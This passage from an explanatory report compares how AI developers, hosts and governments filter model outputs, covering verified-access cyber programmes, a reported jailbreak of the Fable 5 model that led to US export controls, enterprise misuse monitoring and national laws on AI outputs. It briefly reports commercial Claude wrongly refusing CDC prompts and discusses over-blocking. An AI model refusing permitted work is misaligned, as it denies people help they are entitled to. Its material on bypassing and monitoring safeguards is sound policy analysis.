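Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18. If the system recognises 90 of them and mistakes 5% of the 900 adults for teenagers, it applies the stricter teenage rules to 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of the people under those rules are adults. The other ten teenagers get the adult rules. The real figures may be much better or worse. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo points out that the company hasn't promised to publish error rates for age prediction.

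### Looser rules for verified professionals

Security professionals often need the kind of help that a cybersecurity gate blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, each with looser safeguards than the last:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware | Authorised attacks on systems to find weaknesses | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
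| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants prove their identity and describe their work. Organisations that want Red Team Access must also attest that they run background checks and control their staff's devices, among other precautions. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, so the government helps decide who gets the loosest rules.

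Anthropic's usage policy applies in full at every level, and the company prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference for everyone. In a September email to a participant, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it would keep blocking ransomware development regardless of verification. The email also offered a form, which ordinary users don't get, for disputing wrong blocks on approved work.

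Approval gives the customer some authority. In large organisations, administrators choose which staff or projects get the looser rules. Customers need separate approval to extend those rules to their own clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a client prompt the model directly.

The host can keep customers from using a looser rule even after the developer has agreed to it. According to an earlier version of the programme's page, which Anthropic published in October, the programme normally requires human review of automated safety flags. Amazon Bedrock didn't support such review, so its customers could join only if they were exempt from Anthropic's data retention rules.

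That version also lists reasons for turning organisations away. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an applicant to share its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Two companies doing the same work may therefore get different policies because of where they are based or whom they serve.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to OpenAI, approved defenders get fewer refusals from its classifiers, while requests that could enable real-world harm remain restricted. In its related Daybreak programme, an administrator enables access for a person or project. OpenAI says the person can then turn on reduced refusals for a particular request in the Codex app, so two requests from the same person can fall under different policies.

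Programmes for biologists are narrower. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, after checking their biosafety and security. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic is working with the US government to set up a programme that lets life scientists use Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs (2026) describes it as invite-only, so a researcher who is willing to prove their identity may still have no way to apply.

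### How the US government took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, the US government changed a commercial policy gate without passing a law about outputs. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government learned of the report.

On Friday 12 June, the government imposed export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. The order barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic employees, from using either model, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

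The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A user's internet address suggests only a location, so relying on it would have misclassified a French engineer in Ohio and an American one in Paris. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, including US citizens, whom the order didn't cover. *Greenberg Traurig's AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the episode, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls that check users' nationality.

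Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the report and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards.

The US government let selected US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the export controls on 30 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable returned the next day.

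The government had never published a standard for how serious a bypass must be before it acts, and Anthropic argued that the industry needed one. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond tools that are already available
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
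- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. Weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same software flaws, and the technique unlocked only one behaviour, which fell within the gate's safety margin. But most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor. An official who knew on 12 June only that somebody had bypassed the safeguards of a very capable model might reasonably have judged it differently.

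In response to the episode, Anthropic also promised to let government officials test powerful new models and their safeguards before release, and to share significant bypasses and the safeguards it builds against them. Officials can now ask for changes to a gate before the public uses it.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

A gate that judges one exchange at a time can miss an attack spread over many sessions and accounts. To detect such attacks, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic says the change affected organisations with "zero data retention" agreements, under which it had discarded their prompts and answers after processing. It already kept data from its consumer plans.

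Many banks, hospitals and law firms objected, since they have legal duties about who may see their records. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative, which Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes. It divides the work like this:

1. The customer stores the record of its activity in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of that record for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber weapons or signs of stolen passwords.
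3. When they find something, the alert goes to the customer.
4. The customer's staff review it, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

Anthropic thus decides what counts as suspicious, and the customer investigates. The system supplements the gate that checks each answer, and Anthropic says it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Customers have to pay for the storage and, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, find people to handle the alerts.

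This split suits cases in which the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank employee's stolen password at three in the morning, the bank has good reason to act, and its staff can quickly find out whether the employee was working. But if the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, the alert may go to them.

Anthropic planned to phase in the system from the autumn, and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention in the meantime. OpenAI had previewed a similar design in August. OpenAI says its version would send the company a narrowly defined safety signal without exposing the prompts or answers behind it (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). The Stack notes that Anthropic's version still requires monitoring, so customers gain control over the data but can't opt out of the detection.

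### The Pentagon dispute

A developer can also have a policy without a gate to enforce it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California compares commercial Claude with Claude Gov, a version for national security users. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene in real time. In 2025 these safeguards led commercial Claude to refuse some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

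Claude Gov has only a limited monitor. It records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and it can't stop an answer. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed some things that its commercial policy restricted, including offensive cyber operations. It banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but only by contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

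In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first and that existing law on the second didn't account for what AI could do. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. When it refused, the government designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or compromise a product, and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

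Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation 2–1. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The dissenting judge read the law as aimed at sabotage and data theft, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

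On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it, since the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Supporters of the government object to a supplier having any say over lawful military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over how the military uses it. Anthropic couldn't have switched Claude Gov off in the middle of an operation, which answers part of this worry. But a commander may still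 have to ask lawyers whether a lawful plan would breach a software contract.

The dispute shows that the state's place at the top of the table depends on its role. Anthropic had to comply with the government's export restrictions but could refuse its terms for buying software, though the courts are still deciding how far the government may punish a refusal. The government has since tried to settle the matter by order. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on.

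### The case for one central gate

For most hosted models, the developer runs one gate for everybody, with exceptions for verified users. Defenders of this arrangement say the rules are consistent, one party is accountable, and repairs are quick. Each claim has some merit and a matching drawback.

A central gate applies the same weapons policy to every product. If each deployer wrote its own, an attacker could try each product in turn and use the one with the weakest policy. A central gate also means that a small business does not have to write its own policy on nerve agents.

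The objection to a central gate is that a government can suppress a subject by putting pressure on only one company. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014) that automated filtering and blocking can have the same effect as a prior restraint when governments press internet companies to do it. A prior restraint is an official act that stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts are especially suspicious of it. The filter stops the speech before any judge has found it unlawful, often without the speaker's knowledge, and the speaker then has to fight to reverse the decision.

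The June episode partly fits this description. The government acted, a company tightened its classifier, and the change also affected programmers with harmless requests, who got no hearing. The comparison has limits, because the satirist whom a chatbot refuses can still draw the flyer by hand and publish it. Whether a gate on one tool also restrains the person using it depends on how many other tools that person has.

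Companies' choices affect what people can write with these tools. Greene and Shapiro, in a chapter for a report led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek for social media posts on both sides of 19 issues. Neither model refused any request, but when they asked for a post answering "no" to a question, both models wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time. The OpenAI model tended to resist arguing against free speech, and DeepSeek's resisted claims that China was destabilising the Middle East.

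Since nothing was blocked outright, these results probably reflect how the companies trained their models more than any gate. They are still relevant because the two models resisted different things, and a user who can choose between several companies' rules is less exposed to any one company's preferences.

With a central gate, there is one company to complain to, investigate or sue. When the developer, host and deployer each run a filter, a user may be unable to find out which filter caused a block, and each company can blame the others.

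The developer writes the rules, applies them and hears the complaints, so knowing that it is responsible doesn't give anyone power over it. Users mostly cannot appeal when it blocks a single answer. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw even verified professionals' access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It consulted experts when it rewrote the rules of its biology gate, but it chose those experts and made the final decision.

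Some developers have experimented with asking the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Roughly half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own. The researchers trained a model on each list. The one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests and was about as capable as the other. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge sample answers and compared their views with its Model Spec. Their views mostly matched the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some of the changes proposed in response to the disagreements.

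Both experiments dealt with how a model should behave, not with what a gate should block. The companies also chose the questions and decided which results to use, so the experiments were closer to consultation than to voting. In a public vote on a weapons classifier, few voters would know which chemistry questions are dangerous, and publishing the details could help attackers.

Policy gates can be repaired faster when the model's developer runs them. Anthropic trained one new classifier in June, and it protected every Fable user as soon as the model returned. If thousands of deployers had run their own gates, some would have taken months to install the fix and others would never have heard of it.

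But a central gate spreads each mistake to everyone. The new classifier's false positives affected all Fable users at once, as did the biology gate's blocks at launch. Separate gates, however, give attackers more chances. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models, and each company's gate has an independent 10% chance of missing a particular attack. An attacker who tries all ten has a 65% chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.9^10), compared with 10% if the companies share one gate.

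The same arithmetic helps honest users. If each of ten gates has an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking a virologist's question, the chance that all ten block it is one in ten billion. With a single shared gate, it is one in ten. Real gates make similar mistakes because companies train them on similar data, so the true difference between the two cases is smaller. Variety still makes it easier for both honest and dishonest users to get an answer.

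The balance therefore depends on the rule. A single leak of working instructions for a weapon could be a disaster, so it is worth blocking them on every service even if some virologists then have nowhere else to go. A missed violation in political satire does little harm, but a wrong block on every service at once would do a lot. A sensible division would have the developer set rules for a short list of severe harms and leave contested subjects to deployers, who know their audience and compete with one another. Current practice partly resembles this, though developers' usage policies cover far more than severe harms.

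### Where central control ends

Whoever runs a model from published weights can leave out the gate. The developer can release a classifier alongside the model, as Meta did with Llama Guard, but the person running the model decides whether to connect it. Refusals trained into the model remain after download, although further training can weaken them. A licence may forbid certain uses, but as with the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, the developer can't see how the model is used and can't intervene.

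The other parties keep some of their power. A company that rents out servers can enforce its own terms on anyone who runs the model there. A business that builds a product on open weights can install any gate it likes, including a classifier that reads a policy the business wrote. The state can still prosecute people for what they create or do with the model. Many people will also keep using hosted versions, because the largest models need expensive hardware.

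A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer change the rules for everyone who uses it. Anthropic could obey the order of 12 June because Fable and Mythos ran on servers that it and its partners controlled. Moonshot has published weights for models in its Kimi K2 series, and people who downloaded them can keep running their copies whatever a government later orders Moonshot to do.

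## What the law requires in different countries

To decide what its gate must block in a given country, a company needs to know which outputs are unlawful there, who must prevent them, whether that party must act before anyone uses the model or only faces liability afterwards, and what the penalty is. The laws compared here restrict what a model may produce, unlike the export order on Fable 5, which restricted who could use a model.

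Some laws require only a label. If a law requires a mark on every AI-generated picture, a gate can release all the pictures as long as some part of the system adds the mark. If a law requires blocking certain content, the gate has to classify each output, and it will misclassify some.

### China: a test before launch

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They forbid, among other things, incitement to subvert the state, pornography, discrimination and harmful false information. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models a company uses only internally. The provider is legally responsible for the output as its producer. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A provider that discovers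 illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

The measures don't say how often a model may fail. A national standard does, and the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) gives its full text. The standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
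| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, region, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invading privacy, using someone's likeness |
| Failures in specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information |

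"Harming the national image" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, since nobody can say in advance everything it covers. A provider asked for the satirical flyer about China's own president would probably block it, because the provider bears the consequences of guessing wrong.

Before the assessment, the provider prepares four collections of material:

1. A keyword library with at least 10,000 entries, updated every week. It needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 for each type of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider decides where the other 7,500 go.
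2. A bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks and every language and medium the service supports.
3. A bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse.
4. A bank of at least 500 questions that the model must not refuse. These deal with subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health.

The provider updates the question banks every month. Assessors then draw random samples from them:

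| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks, as judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks, as judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Model refuses what it must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Model refuses what it must not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% |

With 300 questions in each refusal test, the model may answer at most 15 that it should refuse and refuse at most 15 that it should answer. A model that refused everything would pass the first test and fail the second. The second test also prevents the provider from having the model decline every question about Chinese politics, so the model has to give answers that are free of all 31 risks.

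These figures measure the model much more than the gate. The standard applies its 90% pass mark to "model-generated content", which it defines as the model's direct, unprocessed output. A provider therefore can't pass by putting a strict output filter around a model that would otherwise fail. The refusal tests also measure the model's own behaviour. The standard sets no pass mark for the answers that reach the user.

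Assessors check the gate mainly through documents. They read the technical documents to confirm that the service uses tools such as keywords and classifiers to examine what users type. They also check that the provider has published a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal material, and they interview the staff who monitor the service. When a model runs on a phone or other device, the standard does require output checks. A security module on the device must review generated content with tools such as a keyword library, keep logs, and fetch new keywords when online.

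The percentages make passing look like stronger evidence than it is, because the provider writes the questions. The standard also recommends using risky test questions to improve the model, and a model trained on one set of questions will do well on a similar set. However, the Financial Times reported in 2024 that regulators also test companies' models with their own questions before approving them.

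The catalogue entry, Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), lists the standard as recommended rather than compulsory. But the standard's introduction says that it supports registration and testing, so a provider that ignored it would probably have trouble registering. The American editors of the English translation doubt that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

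In China, penalties come from other laws. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious failures to stop prohibited information. Regulators can also suspend the service, which would cost a large company far more.

### European Union: a ban on systems without safeguards

The EU has no list like China's, and its AI Act leaves most unlawful speech to other legislation. Since 2 December 2026, however, the Act has banned two kinds of system (text reproduced in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The first ban covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The second covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added both through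 an amending regulation that has been in force since 27 July, with a grace period (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026).

Read literally, the ban might catch any image generator that somebody once tricked into producing a nude. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows it in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but don't create duties by themselves. A company that supplies a system breaks the ban in either of two situations:

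- The company intends the system to produce such material.
- Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

"Nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, fall under the first. The second matters for general image generators, which companies may sell only with some form of protection. The recital's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts, classifying and filtering content, and detecting abuse. A company can choose among these, so the law doesn't strictly require a gate. But a company that hosted an image generator and never checked its outputs would have difficulty showing that its safeguards were adequate.

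Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The company must allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". Downloading the weights and retraining the model is a technical modification, but rewording a prompt is not, so a gate that fails against simple rewording would probably be inadequate. If people report a successful bypass, the company must take reasonable corrective measures, and what is reasonable depends partly on whether it released the model openly.

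This test is much less exact than China's 90% threshold, but it can become stricter without a change in the law, because an old classifier no longer matches the state of the art once competitors deploy better ones.

The recital also addresses whether the person in a picture consented, which no gate can determine from the picture itself. A company that intends its system to make intimate images must distribute it in a way that allows consent to be reliably collected and proven.

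If the satirist wants an image of the president naked on the throne, a cartoon falls outside the ban, which doesn't apply to cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. The ban does cover a photorealistic version, even if the throne floats among the clouds, because the body looks real and the text that Jarovsky quotes has no general exception for satire. A gate that enforces the ban therefore has to check the style of an image as well as its subject.

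A business or person using someone else's system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material. Generating the material by accident doesn't break the ban, and neither does using a poorly protected system to make lawful pictures.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the bans. The largest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Jarovsky notes that the higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €140 million. People can complain to the authorities or go to court. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

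NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge enforcement. But a company that built its business on such images has no reason to install a gate until an authority acts against it, so the Commission is also working through intermediaries. On the first day of the ban, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps from spreading.

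### What ChatGPT's designation adds

The Commission sent those requests under the Digital Services Act, which also places extra duties on ChatGPT. AFP's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August as a very large online search engine, a category for search services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI then had four months, until the end of December, to comply.

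ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT creates for society, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, mental well-being, elections and public security. OpenAI must also pay for an independent audit every year, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The designation doesn't make any new output unlawful, because the Act takes its definition of illegal content from other EU and national laws.

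This shifts the focus of policy gates from single answers to patterns. One wrong answer about a polling date is a mistake, but if ChatGPT gives thousands of voters the wrong date, OpenAI has to find out why and address it. The law largely leaves the choice of measures to the company, which might add a classifier, retrain the model or show a link to the election authority.

The list of risks also includes harm to fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression. A gate that blocked most political satire could therefore be a risk that OpenAI has to reduce. It is unknown how heavily the Commission will weigh excessive blocking, because it has never supervised a chatbot under these rules.

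### United Kingdom: a gap for standalone chatbots

The UK's Online Safety Act places duties on search services and on services where users share content with one another. Parliament wrote it this way because it was concerned about harms from posts and search results. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the Act covers a chatbot that searches the live internet or lets users share its output, but not one that only generates its own answers and has no sharing function.

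Suppose two companies run the same model with the same weak gate, but only one adds web search. A user asks each model for encouragement to self-harm, and both provide it without searching. Only the company that added search has duties under the UK's Online Safety Act. In 2026, Ofcom investigated X over sexualised images made with Grok, but because of this gap it couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

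The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government close the gap through regulations, which need less parliamentary time than a new law. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on which services the rules should cover and what they should require. The consultation extends to image, video and audio generators and to tools that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year.

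Companies covered by the new rules would have to assess the risk that their service will generate illegal material, and then reduce it. Ofcom could fine a company that failed to do so £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. As in the EU, the duty would begin before any harm occurs, but companies would not need official approval before launching a model.

The criminal law already applies to people who use these chatbots. Someone who uses any of them to make an intimate image of a neighbour without consent commits the offence created in 2025. But until the regulations exist, the company behind the chatbot has no duty to try to prevent this.

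### United States: liability mostly after publication

American lawmakers have much less freedom to require filtering. The First Amendment prevents the government from restricting speech because of its content, apart from narrow exceptions such as incitement, true threats, defamation, obscenity and sexual images of real children. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated sexual images of children that involved no real child, so prosecutors generally have to show that a wholly invented image is obscene. British prosecutors don't have to show this for realistic images.

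Courts have not yet settled whether these limits protect a chatbot's output. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) bases the case for protection partly on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 decision in which the Supreme Court gave video games full protection. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a companion chatbot's words were speech.

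In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to block deceptive AI-generated material about elections, because it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The same judge struck down a related California ban on distributing such material because it violated the First Amendment. Section 230 may not protect a company whose own model generated the offending text, since no user provided it.

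The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, avoids most of these difficulties by targeting publication. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of a person without their consent, including a realistic AI-generated one. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can seek civil penalties from platforms that fail to do so.

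The Act doesn't require a gate on generation. An image generator with no public gallery could make the picture without breaking the removal rule, because there would be no published copy to remove. Under the EU's ban, a company selling that generator without safeguards could be liable, even if no picture ever left a user's computer.

States have gone further with companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Under a California law in force since January 2026, an operator must maintain a procedure to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Since November 2025, New York has required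 operators of companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Of American laws, these state laws come closest to requiring companies to filter output, and they are narrow enough that a court might uphold them.

### How the draft FTC statement could penalise over-filtering

All the duties described so far punish companies for letting something through, except China's 5% limit on needless refusals and the EU's general concern for free expression. In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat some steering of outputs as deception. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, to AI companies. The FTC (2026) noted in its announcement that the proposal followed a December 2025 presidential order against state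 laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs".

The argument goes as follows, in the summary by the law firm Steptoe:

1. AI companies market their systems as tools that give the best answers the technology allows.
2. Users therefore reasonably expect accurate answers that serve their own purposes.
3. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other purpose, without saying so, misleads them.
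4. Its motive makes no difference, even if it was obeying a state law.

The main example is Colorado's AI Act. The FTC fears that a developer facing liability for discriminatory results would change its model's answers to reduce that risk. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that, under this theory, training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses might itself break consumer law.

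The draft is mainly about how companies train and design models, but a gate can steer answers too. Suppose a user asks a chatbot which of two neighbourhoods has more burglaries, and the company's gate flags the question because the answer might encourage discrimination against the people who live there. The legal risk would depend on what the gate did next:

| Response | What the user believes | Risk under the draft |
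|---|---|---|
| Refuses and says that a policy applies | The chatbot won't answer | Low, unless the company advertised that it answers everything |
| Passes the question to a weaker model without notice | This is the best answer available | Higher |
| Silently rewrites the answer to say that the areas are similar | The areas are similar | Highest |

The FTC hasn't ruled on any of these, so the ranking is an inference from its theory. The hidden safeguard that Anthropic briefly used in Fable 5 would have been hard to defend under that theory. Anthropic disclosed it only in a long system card that few users would read. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the draft suggests that a disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

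The draft also treats errors differently from deliberate choices. Errors caused by the limits of the technology, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), don't break Section 5 by themselves. A classifier's mistaking a harmless question for a harmful one might be treated the same way. A safety margin would not, because the company deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless. If the company advertises the product as answering freely and never mentions the margin, the margin looks like the undisclosed objective that the FTC describes.

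The draft would make a wrong block worse for a company, which raises the threshold under the cost rule. If a miss starts out 999 times as bad as a wrong block, and legal exposure makes the wrong block ten times worse than before, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%. A company could avoid much of this exposure by telling users clearly what it filters, which is probably cheaper than changing the filter.

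Steptoe thinks prominent and persistent disclosure could let a company comply with both the FTC and Colorado. Arnold & Porter is less sure that a general notice, such as one saying that the system follows anti-discrimination law, would be enough. The firm also warns that a business that only fine-tunes or deploys someone else's model might face an inquiry, even though it can't control many of the model's features.

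Parts of the legal basis are weak. "Accuracy" is hard to define for a system that also has to be brief, safe and relevant. The privacy association IAPP points out that it could mean faithfulness to the training data or to the world, and that the FTC accepts in its draft that users may want other things, such as entertainment. Fentonmiller objects that the FTC doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. In a joint comment with two other advocacy groups, EFF (2026) argued that the policy would impose a prior restraint based on viewpoint by making the FTC the judge of which outputs are accurate enough. The groups also feared "jawboning", in which officials use vague threats to get companies to change what they publish.

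The FTC would probably answer that the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. That argument is strongest when a company has promised neutrality and secretly broken the promise. It is much weaker when the company has only described its chatbot as helpful, because treating that description as a promise would make nearly every editorial choice count as deception.

The comment period ended on 31 July, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even a final version would have limited force. BCLP (2026), another law firm, notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance. The FTC would still have to prove deception in each case. A first violation of Section 5 usually leads to an order to stop, with civil penalties only if the company breaks the order. But a company under investigation has to pay lawyers and hand over documents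 long before a court rules, so even a weak legal theory can influence where the company sets its threshold.

### India and Japan

India pushes companies to filter by taking legal immunity away from those that don't. Its amended Information Technology Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cover realistic synthetic audio and pictures. A service that lets people create such media must use reasonable technical measures, such as automated tools, to stop them from making unlawful material. This includes child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, forged documents, help with making explosives or weapons, and deceptive depictions of real people or events.

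In India, a company that breaks the rules can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection that online intermediaries have against liability for their users' content. The penalty then depends on which law the content breaks. This threat is serious for a social network with millions of posts, but less clear for a chatbot company, which may never have had immunity for words and pictures that its own model produced. Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of an order from a court or the government. That leaves little time to consult a lawyer, so platforms have a reason to remove the content before reviewing the order.

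The satirist's drawing would mostly fall outside the rules on synthetic media, since nobody would mistake it for a photograph. Ordinary Indian law on defamation and public order would still apply.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, contains no list of forbidden outputs and no fines. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses of AI, give advice and publish what it finds. A company that ignored the advice would risk damage to its reputation and perhaps a stricter law later.

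Japan punishes unlawful content through general laws that don't mention AI. In April 2025, police used the country's old obscenity law to arrest four people accused of selling posters of AI-generated nude women. The image generator's provider had no specific duty to prevent the pictures. A company operating in Japan can therefore design its policy gate largely as it likes, but with less certainty about what the authorities will accept.

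### Duties to label

Laws that require labels are spreading faster than laws that require blocking. Labelling is also easier to automate, because a system can mark everything it generates without judging the content. Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content, along with hidden labels in the file's data. India requires lawful synthetic media to carry a prominent label and embedded information about its origin.

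On 2 August 2026, the EU began requiring chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, deepfakes to carry a label, and generated content to carry a mark that software can read, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the mark. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine for breaking these rules as €15 million or 3% of turnover, less than half the maximum for breaking the nudification ban.

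The UK has no general duty of this kind yet, but the government has set up a taskforce to make recommendations. The United States has no federal duty either, though California and New York require companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human.

Labeling a banned output as AI-generated never makes it lawful. A sexual deepfake marked "made with AI" still breaks the EU's ban, because it harms the person shown even when viewers know the picture is fake.

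### The systems compared

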